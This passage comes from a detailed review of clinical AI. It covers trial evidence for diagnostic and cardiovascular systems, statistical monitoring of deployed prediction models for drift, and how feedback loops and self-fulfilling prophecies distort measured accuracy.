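| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

In this trial, the system alone was no more accurate than the doctors were without it, so the result was predictable. A stronger model might therefore help more here than it would have in the trial with the public. The trial was also small, with about 120 answers in each group. It could reliably detect only gains of around 18 percentage points or more, so the ten-point difference in the second row could be real.

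The doctors saved almost two minutes per case, but they also became overconfident. With the system's help, their average confidence was 57%, while only 33% of their first choices were correct. An overconfident doctor may stop looking for other explanations, and a trial on written cases can't measure any resulting harm to patients.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result from a more elaborate design. The trial gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the model each analysed a written case, then the model listed their points of agreement and disagreement and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own answer first, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

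An earlier trial used the same cases with an unmodified language model and found no significant improvement, although the model scored very well on its own in both trials. Everett and colleagues conclude that the gain came from the way doctors worked with the model, but this relies on a comparison between two trials, so it is suggestive at most. The 75% comes from doctors' own first answers in the group that consulted the model second, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from looking at the case again.

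Everett and colleagues also found that the model tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses, which makes it of little use as a second opinion when the doctor is wrong. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first.

These trials used invented scenarios or written cases, but the San Diego trial mentioned earlier involved real patients with sepsis. In that trial, feedback from language models improved compliance with the US standard for sepsis care, with the largest gain in a part that depends heavily on documentation. Neither intensive care admissions nor deaths within 30 days differed significantly.

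### Thirty-one trials in cardiovascular care

Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed 31 randomised trials published by April 2026. Twenty-two had a positive result on their main outcome, and nine found no significant effect. Most of these outcomes were process outcomes or other indirect measures. AI saved time in all six trials that measured how long a procedure took.

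Only three trials used what the review calls a hard clinical endpoint, and all three were positive:

- In a Chinese trial of 21,603 patients with stroke, hospitals with an AI decision-support system had 26% fewer new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths over three months (95% confidence interval 7% to 42%).
- In a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 hospital patients, alerts from an AI reading of the electrocardiogram reduced deaths within 90 days by 17% (1% to 30%).
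- In a trial of 357 patients with a persistent irregular heartbeat, AI guidance on which heart tissue to destroy made the problem less likely to return within a year.

The Taiwanese result is encouraging but only just statistically significant. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that among patients with a high-risk electrocardiogram, 0.2% died of heart disease with the alerts and 2.4% without. An alert is unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten of these deaths, so chance probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers found that high-risk patients received more intensive care after an alert, but they have not fully explained how the alerts saved lives.

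Ong and colleagues also pooled three trials of systems that analyse medical images and found 26% fewer major cardiovascular events. More than nine tenths of the patients came from the Chinese stroke trial, so the pooled result adds little to that trial's own finding. The result was no longer statistically significant when any one of the three trials was removed.

The largest trial in the review covered 1,553,175 patients and gave some British general practices AI stethoscopes and training in their use. New diagnoses of heart failure were no more common in those practices than in others (rate ratio 0.94, 0.86 to 1.02). Three smaller trials of similar technology had together suggested a rise of about a third in diagnoses. Because the large trial supplied the device to whole practices, it also tested whether doctors would use it.

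Only one of the 31 trials tested a language model, in 107 patients with a suspected inherited disease of the heart muscle. Specialists preferred the assessments that cardiologists wrote with the model's help in 46.7% of cases and those written without it in 32.7%. This positive result reflects experts' opinions of the assessments, not the patients' health.

### Where benefit appeared

| System | Accuracy evidence | Result in use |
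|---|---|---|
| Transpara in MASAI | Promising on past mammograms | More cancers found with less work |
| US computer-aided detection | Promising on test sets | No gain in accuracy |
| CONCERN | AUROC about 0.95 | Fewer deaths |
| SCREEN's fixed rule | Misses many early cases | Fewer deaths, but only after adjustment |
| Kidney-injury alert | Accurate almost by definition | No benefit overall |
| Language models for the public | 95% correct alone | No gain |
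| Prof. Valmed | 33% correct alone | Faster, but no gain in accuracy |

The benefits were clearest where the output led directly to a specific action. In MASAI, the score determined whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram, so nobody had to be persuaded to act on it. The electrocardiogram alerts and CONCERN led to more intensive care, which can save a patient who is getting worse. Results were weaker where the software offered information and left people to decide what to do. The kidney alert had the added problem that there is often no specific treatment to give. This pattern comes from a handful of trials of very different systems, so it is still a hypothesis to test.

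Publication bias probably makes the overall record look better than it is, though Ong and colleagues could not test for it because too few trials shared an outcome. It is unlikely to explain all 22 of their positive trials. Two of these only had to show that the AI was no worse, but the other 20 had to show a benefit. If none of the systems worked, about one trial in 40 would show a significant benefit by chance, so researchers would have had to run about 800 trials to get 20 such results.

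Weak methods are a more likely source of false positives. Ong and colleagues judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias. The others often fell short because clinicians and patients knew who had the AI.

Because trials measure different outcomes, it is also hard to say which kinds of system work best. A count of positive trials favours systems with easy targets, such as saving time. The MASAI trial would have counted as a failure on the same data if it had needed to show a reduction in interval cancers.

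## Monitoring a model after deployment

A trial shows how a model affected care during the months the trial ran. A hospital may keep using the model for years afterwards, while its patients, equipment and treatments change. Monitoring shows the hospital whether the model is still accurate and whether staff still respond to it.

### Three kinds of drift

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, classify drift by what changes.

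| What changes | What stays the same | Technical name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The risk of a patient with given inputs | Covariate shift | A hospital begins to admit younger patients |
| How common the outcome is | What patients with and without the outcome look like | Label shift | Flu becomes more common in winter |
| The link between inputs and outcome | The inputs | Concept drift | A vaccine makes covid-19 less deadly |

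*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on unvaccinated patients to predict the risk of death, which would dangerously overestimate that risk once most people had been vaccinated.

Real changes often combine these types. When flu becomes more common, more patients arrive with a fever, so the inputs change too. A fever also becomes more likely to mean flu, so the link between inputs and outcome changes.

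### Measured cases

The first wave of covid-19 caused a sudden change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in four health systems. It compared the week starting 21 days before each system's first covid-19 case with the week starting 21 days after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
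| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that alone would raise the share of patients with an alert, not the number of alerts. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

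The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because more than a quarter of hospitalised covid-19 patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their responses to the alerts mainly for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong treatment.

Kidney-injury models have drifted more slowly. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the next nine years of patients. The models' AUROCs stayed at about 0.75, but their predicted risks became too high. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7%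 at the end would have overestimated it by 24%. The overestimation grew in the regression models but stayed small in the more flexible machine-learning models.

Discrimination can drift too. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, built kidney-injury models from 2010 and 2011 records at the University of Kansas Medical Center. Models refitted to each later year's data usually had a higher AUROC than these, by up to 0.051, and the gap tended to widen over time. Kidney injury became less common there as well, falling from 16.9% of patients in 2010 to 12.8% in 2017, and nearly all of the fall was in mild cases.

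In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month 6 | Calibration slope before deployment | Slope in first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
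| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes after a CT or MRI scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration failed before discrimination. This fits the first three systems, whose AUROCs fell by only 0.01 in the first six months. The fourth system does not clearly fit, because its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 while the confidence interval for its calibration slope still included 1.

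The average slope had already fallen by 0.08 in the first three months, but some of that decline may not have been drift. Stanford's silent tests showed that a model can do worse on live data than on past records from the same hospital, and a silent test here might have revealed such a difference before launch. The further decline after month 6 is better evidence of drift.

Kopanitsa also found that calibration worsened as more inputs were missing or late when the model ran. Changes in patients' demographics had little association with the decline. These findings are worth following up, but they come from four unnamed systems, and the correlation does not show that missing or late data caused the decline.

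### What a hospital can watch, and how soon

| Signal | When it is available | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs, input values, risk scores, alerts per day | Within hours | A broken data feed, new equipment or different patients |
| Alerts that staff open, dismiss or act on | Within days | More false alerts, staff shortages or loss of trust |
| Sensitivity, PPV, AUROC and calibration | Once outcomes are known | A change in accuracy |

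The wait for outcomes varies widely. In Kopanitsa's study, it was 1 to 3 days for transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for outpatient diagnoses. It is 2 years for interval cancers, as in the MASAI trial.

The hospital then needs enough cases to tell a real change from chance. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 290 patients with the outcome before the change and 290 after it, according to the sample-size formula for trials. A hospital with 500 sepsis cases a year would need seven months to see 290. An alert that prompts treatment may also prevent the outcome, which makes later accuracy figures harder to interpret.

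Some outcomes are not recorded unless an expert reviews the case. Awais and Rehman consider it unrealistic to review every scan after deployment. They suggest concentrating on cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, known safety incidents, and alerts that had serious consequences. This is an efficient way to find errors, but it misses cases where both the software and the radiologist were wrong. To estimate sensitivity or PPV, a hospital also needs to review a random sample of scans.

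### Why inputs and accuracy can change separately

Changes in a model's inputs can be detected early, but they do not necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group. They used one neural network to compress each image and another to predict 14 findings, then tested whether recent images and predictions differed from earlier ones. The test detected the arrival of covid-19 after a delay, but the average AUROC for the 14 findings barely changed.

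A model can stay accurate despite a change in the data if the change affects inputs it hardly uses, or if the new patients resemble others on whom it already works well. An average score can also hide a decline on individual findings. In simulated drifts, Kore and colleagues found that scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did.

It is hard to guess which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitoring software detected no shift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It did detect changes in the number of tests for heart failure and blood clots at another hospital, where the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with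 respiratory disease.

The reverse problem, in which outcomes change but inputs do not, is more dangerous because input monitoring cannot detect it. Suppose a vaccine halves every patient's risk of dying, and the model does not use vaccination status. Patients still have the same ages and blood results, so the inputs and scores look normal. The AUROC stays about the same because the ranking of patients by risk has not changed. But a predicted risk of 10% now corresponds to a true risk of 5%, and detecting this requires comparing predictions with observed outcomes.

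Input monitoring also misses some changes in the inputs themselves. With samples of 500 X-rays, Kore and colleagues could not detect even large increases in the share of men, but with 4,000 they detected a 40% increase. A small clinic might need months to collect that many images.

A shift in inputs is therefore a good reason to check accuracy early, but stable inputs are not a reason to skip the check.

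### The cumulative sum chart

Once outcomes arrive, someone has to decide whether a run of errors is more than bad luck. One established tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes as a common way to monitor surgeons. It keeps a running score S, which starts at 0 and changes after each case:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + w)

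The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The weight w depends on whether the model made an error:

- after an error, w = ln(p₁/p₀)
- after a correct prediction, w = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the acceptable error rate and p₁ is the higher rate that the hospital wants to detect. If these are 10% and 20%, w is +0.69 for an error and −0.12 for a correct prediction, so it takes about six correct predictions to cancel one error. The score cannot fall below zero, which prevents a long period of good performance from masking a later decline.

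While the error rate is 10%, the score falls by about 0.04 per case on average, so it stays close to zero. If the rate rises to 20%, the score climbs by about 0.044 per case. With h = 4, the alarm then comes after about 75 cases on average. This is fewer than the 90 or so expected from dividing 4 by 0.044, because the floor at zero cuts off some of the downward movement.

The choice of h is a compromise between fast detection and false alarms. These approximate figures are for a chart that starts at zero:

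| Limit h | Cases until an alarm if the error rate is 20% | Cases until a false alarm if it is still 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 600 |
| 4 | 75 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 100 | 5,000 |

With h = 4, a hospital that learns 20 outcomes a day would detect the doubled error rate after about four days and have a false alarm about every three months. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rose only to 15%, an alarm would take roughly 200 cases, or ten days.

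For a model that predicts risks, it is less obvious what counts as an error. If a patient with a predicted risk of 10% dies, the prediction may still have been right. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* gives weights that take each patient's predicted risk p into account:

- if the outcome occurs, w = ln(R/(1 − p + Rp))
- if it does not, w = ln(1/(1 − p + Rp))

R is the change in the odds that the hospital wants to detect. With R = 2, the chart tests whether the odds of death are twice what the model predicts. A death then adds 0.64 to the score if the predicted risk was 5%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%, because a death in a low-risk patient is stronger evidence that the model underestimates risk. A second chart with R = 0.5 can detect overestimation, which was the problem with the kidney-injury models.

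Both charts can miss a poor calibration slope because errors at high and low risks may cancel out, so the hospital still needs to draw a calibration plot from time to time.

### False alarms from repeated looks

Running an ordinary significance test every week is simple but produces frequent false alarms. At the usual 5% level, with new patients each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A hospital that ran 20 such tests each week, covering different inputs and groups of patients, would have about one false alarm a week. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may stop investigating.

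Dolin and colleagues criticise current monitoring as sporadic and reactive, and argue for tests with known error rates. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If so, it tests whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance it chose in advance, then looks for the patients most affected. The tolerance matters because, in a large enough dataset, even a trivial drop is statistically significant.

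Checking a model's error rate repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. "Anytime-valid" methods limit that chance however often someone checks. For example, to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, an analyst can start with the number 1, then multiply it by 2 (20% divided by 10%) after each error and by 0.89 (80% divided by 90%) after each correct prediction. The analyst raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. If the true error rate is 10% or less, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, even if the analyst checks after every patient for years.

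The logarithm of this product is the CUSUM score without the floor at zero. Removing the floor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but makes the test slow to detect a late change. After 1,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, the product is typically so small that, if the rate then doubled, reaching 20 would take about 900 more cases. The CUSUM chart would need about 75, but it will eventually raise a false alarm even if the error rate never changes.

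The CUSUM chart therefore seems the better choice for a single important measure, such as missed sepsis cases. A hospital with dozens of measures may do better with another group of methods that Dolin and colleagues mention, which limit the share of alarms that are false. The figures here for both approaches assume that patients are independent of one another, so an outbreak on one ward could trigger an alarm by itself.

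### What to do after an alarm

When monitoring detects a problem, staff should first find the cause, because the right response depends on it. They can check which inputs changed and when, and compare those dates with the dates of software updates, new scanners and new laboratory tests. If a data feed has broken, they should repair the feed and leave the model alone. In Toronto's silent test of the kidney-ultrasound model, converting the image files solved most of the problem.

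If the patients or treatments have really changed, the remedy that changes the model least is recalibration. Analysts estimate a new intercept and slope from recent patients and use them to correct every predicted risk. If only the frequency of the outcome has changed, they can instead convert each predicted risk to odds and multiply it by the ratio of the outcome's new odds to its old odds. For example, if the disease used to affect 5% of patients and now affects 1%, a predicted risk of 20% becomes about 4.6%. Neither correction changes how the model ranks patients, so neither can reverse a fall in the AUROC.

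Retraining can improve the ranking, but it needs far more data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies it tested and was least sensitive to how often analysts updated the model and how much past data they used.

Hospitals can update a model on a schedule or when they see signs of drift. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that the developers of QRISK, a British calculator of heart-disease risk, now update it every year. Davis and colleagues recommend keeping to a schedule and also responding to periods of rapid drift. Subasri and colleagues found that updating their neural network when the data shifted worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. They report that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, which must be a mistake or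 an unusual calculation, because a gain that large would take even a model no better than chance from 0.5 to 0.94.

A hospital can also switch the model off, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. This is the safest choice when the model's errors could do serious harm and nobody yet knows the cause. But it has a drawback if staff have come to rely on the model, so they need to know that it is off and what to do instead. Awais and Rehman advise hospitals to decide in advance who reviews a model's performance and who can pause or withdraw it.

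### How an update can do harm

An update can make a model worse in several ways:

- **It can overfit.** If analysts discard the old data and retrain on a few recent months, the model may learn chance patterns. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by combining a model based on old data with one based on new data.
- **It can forget.** A neural network that learns from new patients can become less accurate on kinds of patients it used to handle well. Subasri and colleagues saw this when they trained their model for too long at each update. Patients with rare conditions are most at risk, because the recent data may include few or none of them.
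- **It can adapt to a temporary problem.** Suppose a broken feed stops sending lactate results and the predicted risks become too low. If analysts recalibrate the model upwards, the risks will be too high once someone repairs the feed.
- **It can change the workload.** A recalibrated model with the same threshold may raise twice as many alerts, or half as many.

A hospital can reduce these dangers by treating the update as a new model. It can run the new version silently beside the old one, compare them on patients whose data were not used in the update, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. Checking important subgroups separately, where they have enough cases, would help reveal forgetting.

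### Language-model systems

Dolin and colleagues leave out language models because monitoring is still unsolved even for models that predict risks. Free text is harder to monitor because it provides no single number to compare with an outcome, and two differently worded answers can be equally good.

The model may also change even if the hospital changes nothing. Many systems send text to a model on a vendor's computers, and the vendor can update or withdraw that model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. Its answers differed 25.5% of the time.

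Some of the new answers may have been better, so the 25.5% figure does not measure lost accuracy. Language models can also answer the same question differently on the same day, so researchers would have to repeat each question several times in one session to find out how much of the 25.5% was due to randomness. GPT-4 is several generations old, but newer models can also change between versions, and Guan and colleagues warn that tuning a model to improve some abilities can weaken others.

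If the vendor never updates the model, its medical knowledge gradually goes out of date. The model may recommend a drug that is no longer in the guidelines, and its answers will look as confident as before. Connecting the model to a current library of guidelines can help, but someone has to maintain the library.

Hospitals can adapt the methods used for prediction models. The simplest safeguard is to ask the vendor for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. Hospitals can also keep a private set of test cases with agreed answers and run the model on them every week. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the model's answers beyond the usual randomness must come from the model, its standing instructions or its settings. But this test won't detect changes in the patients or show that the agreed answers are out of date.

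Some features of live output are easy to count. With AI Consult in Kenya, for example, Penda Health could track the share of visits with a red warning and the share of those warnings that clinicians left unresolved. If a vendor's update halved the number of red warnings, the count would show the drop within a day. Clinicians would still have to read the notes to find out whether the lost warnings would have been useful.

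Regularly reviewing a random sample of answers is the closest equivalent to measuring accuracy, but small samples can miss rare problems. If 1% of answers are harmful, a monthly sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error, as the Kenyan studies showed, so a change of reviewers can look like a change in the model. Mixing in some answers from earlier months, without telling the reviewers which they are, would show whether the reviewers' standards had shifted. A second language model could grade every answer, but the hospital would have to check its grades against clinicians' grades and watch for changes in that model too.

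When the vendor replaces the model, the hospital should run a silent test of the new version and have reviewers compare its answers with the old version's, without knowing which is which.

### What stays unknown without monitoring

A hospital that tests a model only before launch cannot tell whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% still have the predicted outcome, whether the model has become worse for one group of patients, or whether staff now dismiss most of its alerts. This may be common. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

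Staff complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring, because people notice some failures much more readily than others. Michigan's nurses spoke up when the sepsis model raised too many alerts. If a broken data feed had instead halved the alerts, their shifts would have become quieter, and each missed patient might have looked like an ordinary case of sepsis caught late.

Even careful monitoring at one hospital will miss some harms that are too rare for a trial to detect, because staff who see one or two cases a year may not connect them with the software. Hospitals that pool their reports are much more likely to recognise the link.

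## When a model changes the outcomes it is judged by

Monitoring compares a model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. But a sepsis alert is meant to change those outcomes. A deployed model's measured accuracy can therefore fall because treatment prompted by the model prevented the outcomes it predicted. Accuracy can also stay high because the model led to harmful decisions that made its predictions come true.

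### A useful model that looks broken

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and save 30 of them. The observed PPV is then 20%, although a silent test would have found 50%. A much worse model whose alerts achieved nothing would produce the same figure:

| | Good model, effective treatment | Poor model, useless treatment |
|---|---|---|
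| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate untreated | 50 | 20 |
| Saved by treatment | 30 | 0 |
| Observed to deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Observed PPV | 20% | 20% |

The hospital's records do not include the figures in the second and third rows, so the two models look the same. The good model's measured sensitivity is also lower in use. If it misses 10 other patients who deteriorate, its sensitivity would be 83% in a silent test (50 of 60) but appears to be 67% in use (20 of 30).

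Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success* that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. A control chart would raise an alarm here, and the usual response, recalibrating the model, could do harm. The recalibrated model would give these patients a risk of 20% instead of 50%. If the alert threshold is 30%, they no longer trigger alerts, so nobody treats them early and half of them deteriorate again. The next recalibration raises their predicted risk back to 50%, and the cycle repeats.

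Some published evidence of drift may partly reflect this effect. In Kopanitsa's study of four systems, the calibration slope fell furthest for the ward-deterioration and sepsis models, to about 0.7. Successful treatment of high-risk patients would also lower the slope, because fewer of them would have the outcome than the model predicted. Kopanitsa acknowledges that predictions may have changed clinicians' behaviour and the recorded outcomes, but did not model this.

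Two checks can help a hospital tell whether a model's accuracy has fallen because its alerts work or because the model has become worse. If the alerts work, the total number of patients who deteriorate should fall, which a worsening model would not cause. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also suggests measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations, because falling accuracy combined with high adherence can be a sign of success. Both checks compare different periods, so other changes in care can distort the results.

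Models that diagnose an existing condition are less exposed to this problem, because flagging an X-ray cannot change whether a bone is broken. But the flag can determine who gets the further scan that would reveal a fracture. If patients without a flag rarely get the scan, many missed fractures are never found, and the model's sensitivity appears higher than it is. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe this as verification bias.

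### A harmful model that looks accurate

The opposite error can occur when doctors treat a poor prognosis as a reason to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO to patients only if a model predicts at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years, developers retrain the model on the new records, and it now predicts a 0% chance of survival for these patients. Even if ECMO had improved enough to save many of them, the records would not show it, because these patients had not received ECMO.

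Doctors use prognostic scores to decide how to treat patients. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

A model can also cause harm by classifying patients as safe. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. These patients had probably done well because hospitals treated them intensively. If doctors had sent such patients home because of the low score, more would probably have died. Monitoring could detect this error because deaths would exceed the prediction, but only after patients had been harmed.

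### How the AUROC can rise when patients die

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model keeps its discrimination. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. With invented numbers:

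| | Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises by 0.10 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart.

The formal result rests on simple assumptions:

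- The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, and the treatment and outcome are also yes-or-no.
- Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, it treats one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one group. The AUROC rises if the gap in outcomes between the groups widens, and falls if it narrows. Whether that is good depends on which group's treatment changed:

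| Before | Change after deployment | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | High-risk patients gain treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Low-risk patients gain treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | High-risk patients lose treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Low-risk patients lose treatment | Benefit | Harm |

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a hospital treats only patients with a good outlook, and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of a good outcome, the AUROC will stay the same or rise. If the hospital used to treat everyone, and the treatment helped the patients who now go without it, the model has harmed them. The proof does not depend on how accurate the model was beforehand, so even an excellent external validation offers no protection. In simulations, the AUROC of some harmful models rose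 by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

A second theorem shows that a model that was well calibrated before deployment stays so only if nobody's treatment changes or the changes don't affect the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. A calibration check would reveal this problem, which the AUROC does not. But ordinary drift could cause the same discrepancy, and recalibrating the model would remove it. The model would then predict 20% and look accurate on both measures, but these patients would still miss out on a treatment that helps them.

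van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. This goes too far. If a model led a hospital to stop a treatment that was not prolonging anyone's life, survival and calibration would stay the same, but patients would be spared the side effects.

Before adopting a model, hospitals usually treat some patients and not others, and most models use many variables. The theorems cover neither case. They prove that a model can cause harm while its AUROC rises, but not how often this happens.

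### Retraining on altered records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated training models on records that earlier predictions had altered. They used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston and changed some outcomes as if staff had acted on a correct warning and saved the patient. The first two results below are for models set to catch 90% of deaths.

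| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a mortality model once after use | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Developers build a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | It has 8% to 15% less specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the first scenario, the records show that a saved patient had dangerous-looking results but survived, so the retrained model learns that such results are less dangerous. The second scenario is similar, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it. In the third, acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which makes the other model's prediction out of date. Rerunning both models after every change in treatment would help, but it requires new measurements.

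In an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), one round of retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 when only 5% of correct warnings led to a saved life. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730.

That effect is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classed as safe, to represent neglect by staff who trusted the model. Such deaths are very hard to predict, so a model that must still catch 90% of all deaths may need to raise many more alarms. The simulation is good evidence that feedback can damage retraining, but not a reliable estimate of how large the damage would be in a real hospital.

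Vaid and colleagues tried giving the new model an input that marked patients whose care an earlier prediction had changed, and separately tried removing those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance, and removal also discards many of the high-risk patients whose data are most useful for training. The researchers recommend that hospitals record when predictions influence care. They also recommend, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), that developers first simulate their updating plan at each site.

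### Estimating the risk without treatment

Lenert and colleagues proposed modelling treatments together with outcomes. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019) that directly modelling treatments is not enough.

In an example from van Geloven and colleagues, a New Zealand model gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years if she takes blood-pressure medication, and 11% if she does not. Stopping the medication would not lower her risk. The predicted risk is higher with medication because people who take it are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

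Sperrin and colleagues want models to predict what would happen if nobody intervened. This risk does not change merely because staff respond better to alerts. To estimate it from ordinary records, analysts can use the flagged patients whom clinicians did not treat, and give more weight to those who resemble the treated ones. In this invented example, clinicians treat most of the sicker patients:

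| Flagged patients | Untreated | Deteriorated while untreated | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sicker | 10 | 8 | 50/10 = 5 | 40 |
| 50 less sick | 30 | 6 | 50/30 = 1.67 | 10 |

A simple count among the untreated patients gives a risk of 35% (14 of 40), which is too low because they were mostly the less sick ones. The weighted estimate correctly gives 50% (50 of 100).

The method fails if clinicians treat every sicker patient, because there are then no untreated sicker patients to count. It also fails if they base their decisions on unrecorded information, such as the suspicions in the debate over TREWS. Hospitals would have to record who received which treatment, when and why, and even then could not prove that the records were complete.

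### Withholding some alerts at random

Randomisation avoids the need for complete records. The software can keep scoring everyone but hide the alerts for, say, a randomly chosen 10% of flagged patients. Doctors still treat these patients if they notice a problem themselves, so their outcomes measure the risk under care without the alert. The hospital can compare this risk directly with the results of the silent test and use the same patients for recalibration.

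Suppose a hospital flags 5,000 patients a year, 20% of whom would deteriorate without alerts, and the alerts prevent one in ten of those cases. Withholding alerts from 500 of the flagged patients each year would lead to about ten additional deteriorations a year. After one year, the hospital could estimate the PPV without alerts to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect serious drift, but confirming that the alerts help would take about seven years. An even split would shorten this to about two and a half years, but half of the flagged patients would go without alerts.

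Staff may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance, which would put patients whose alerts are withheld at greater risk than if the system did not exist. The hospital should therefore tell staff that it withholds some alerts.

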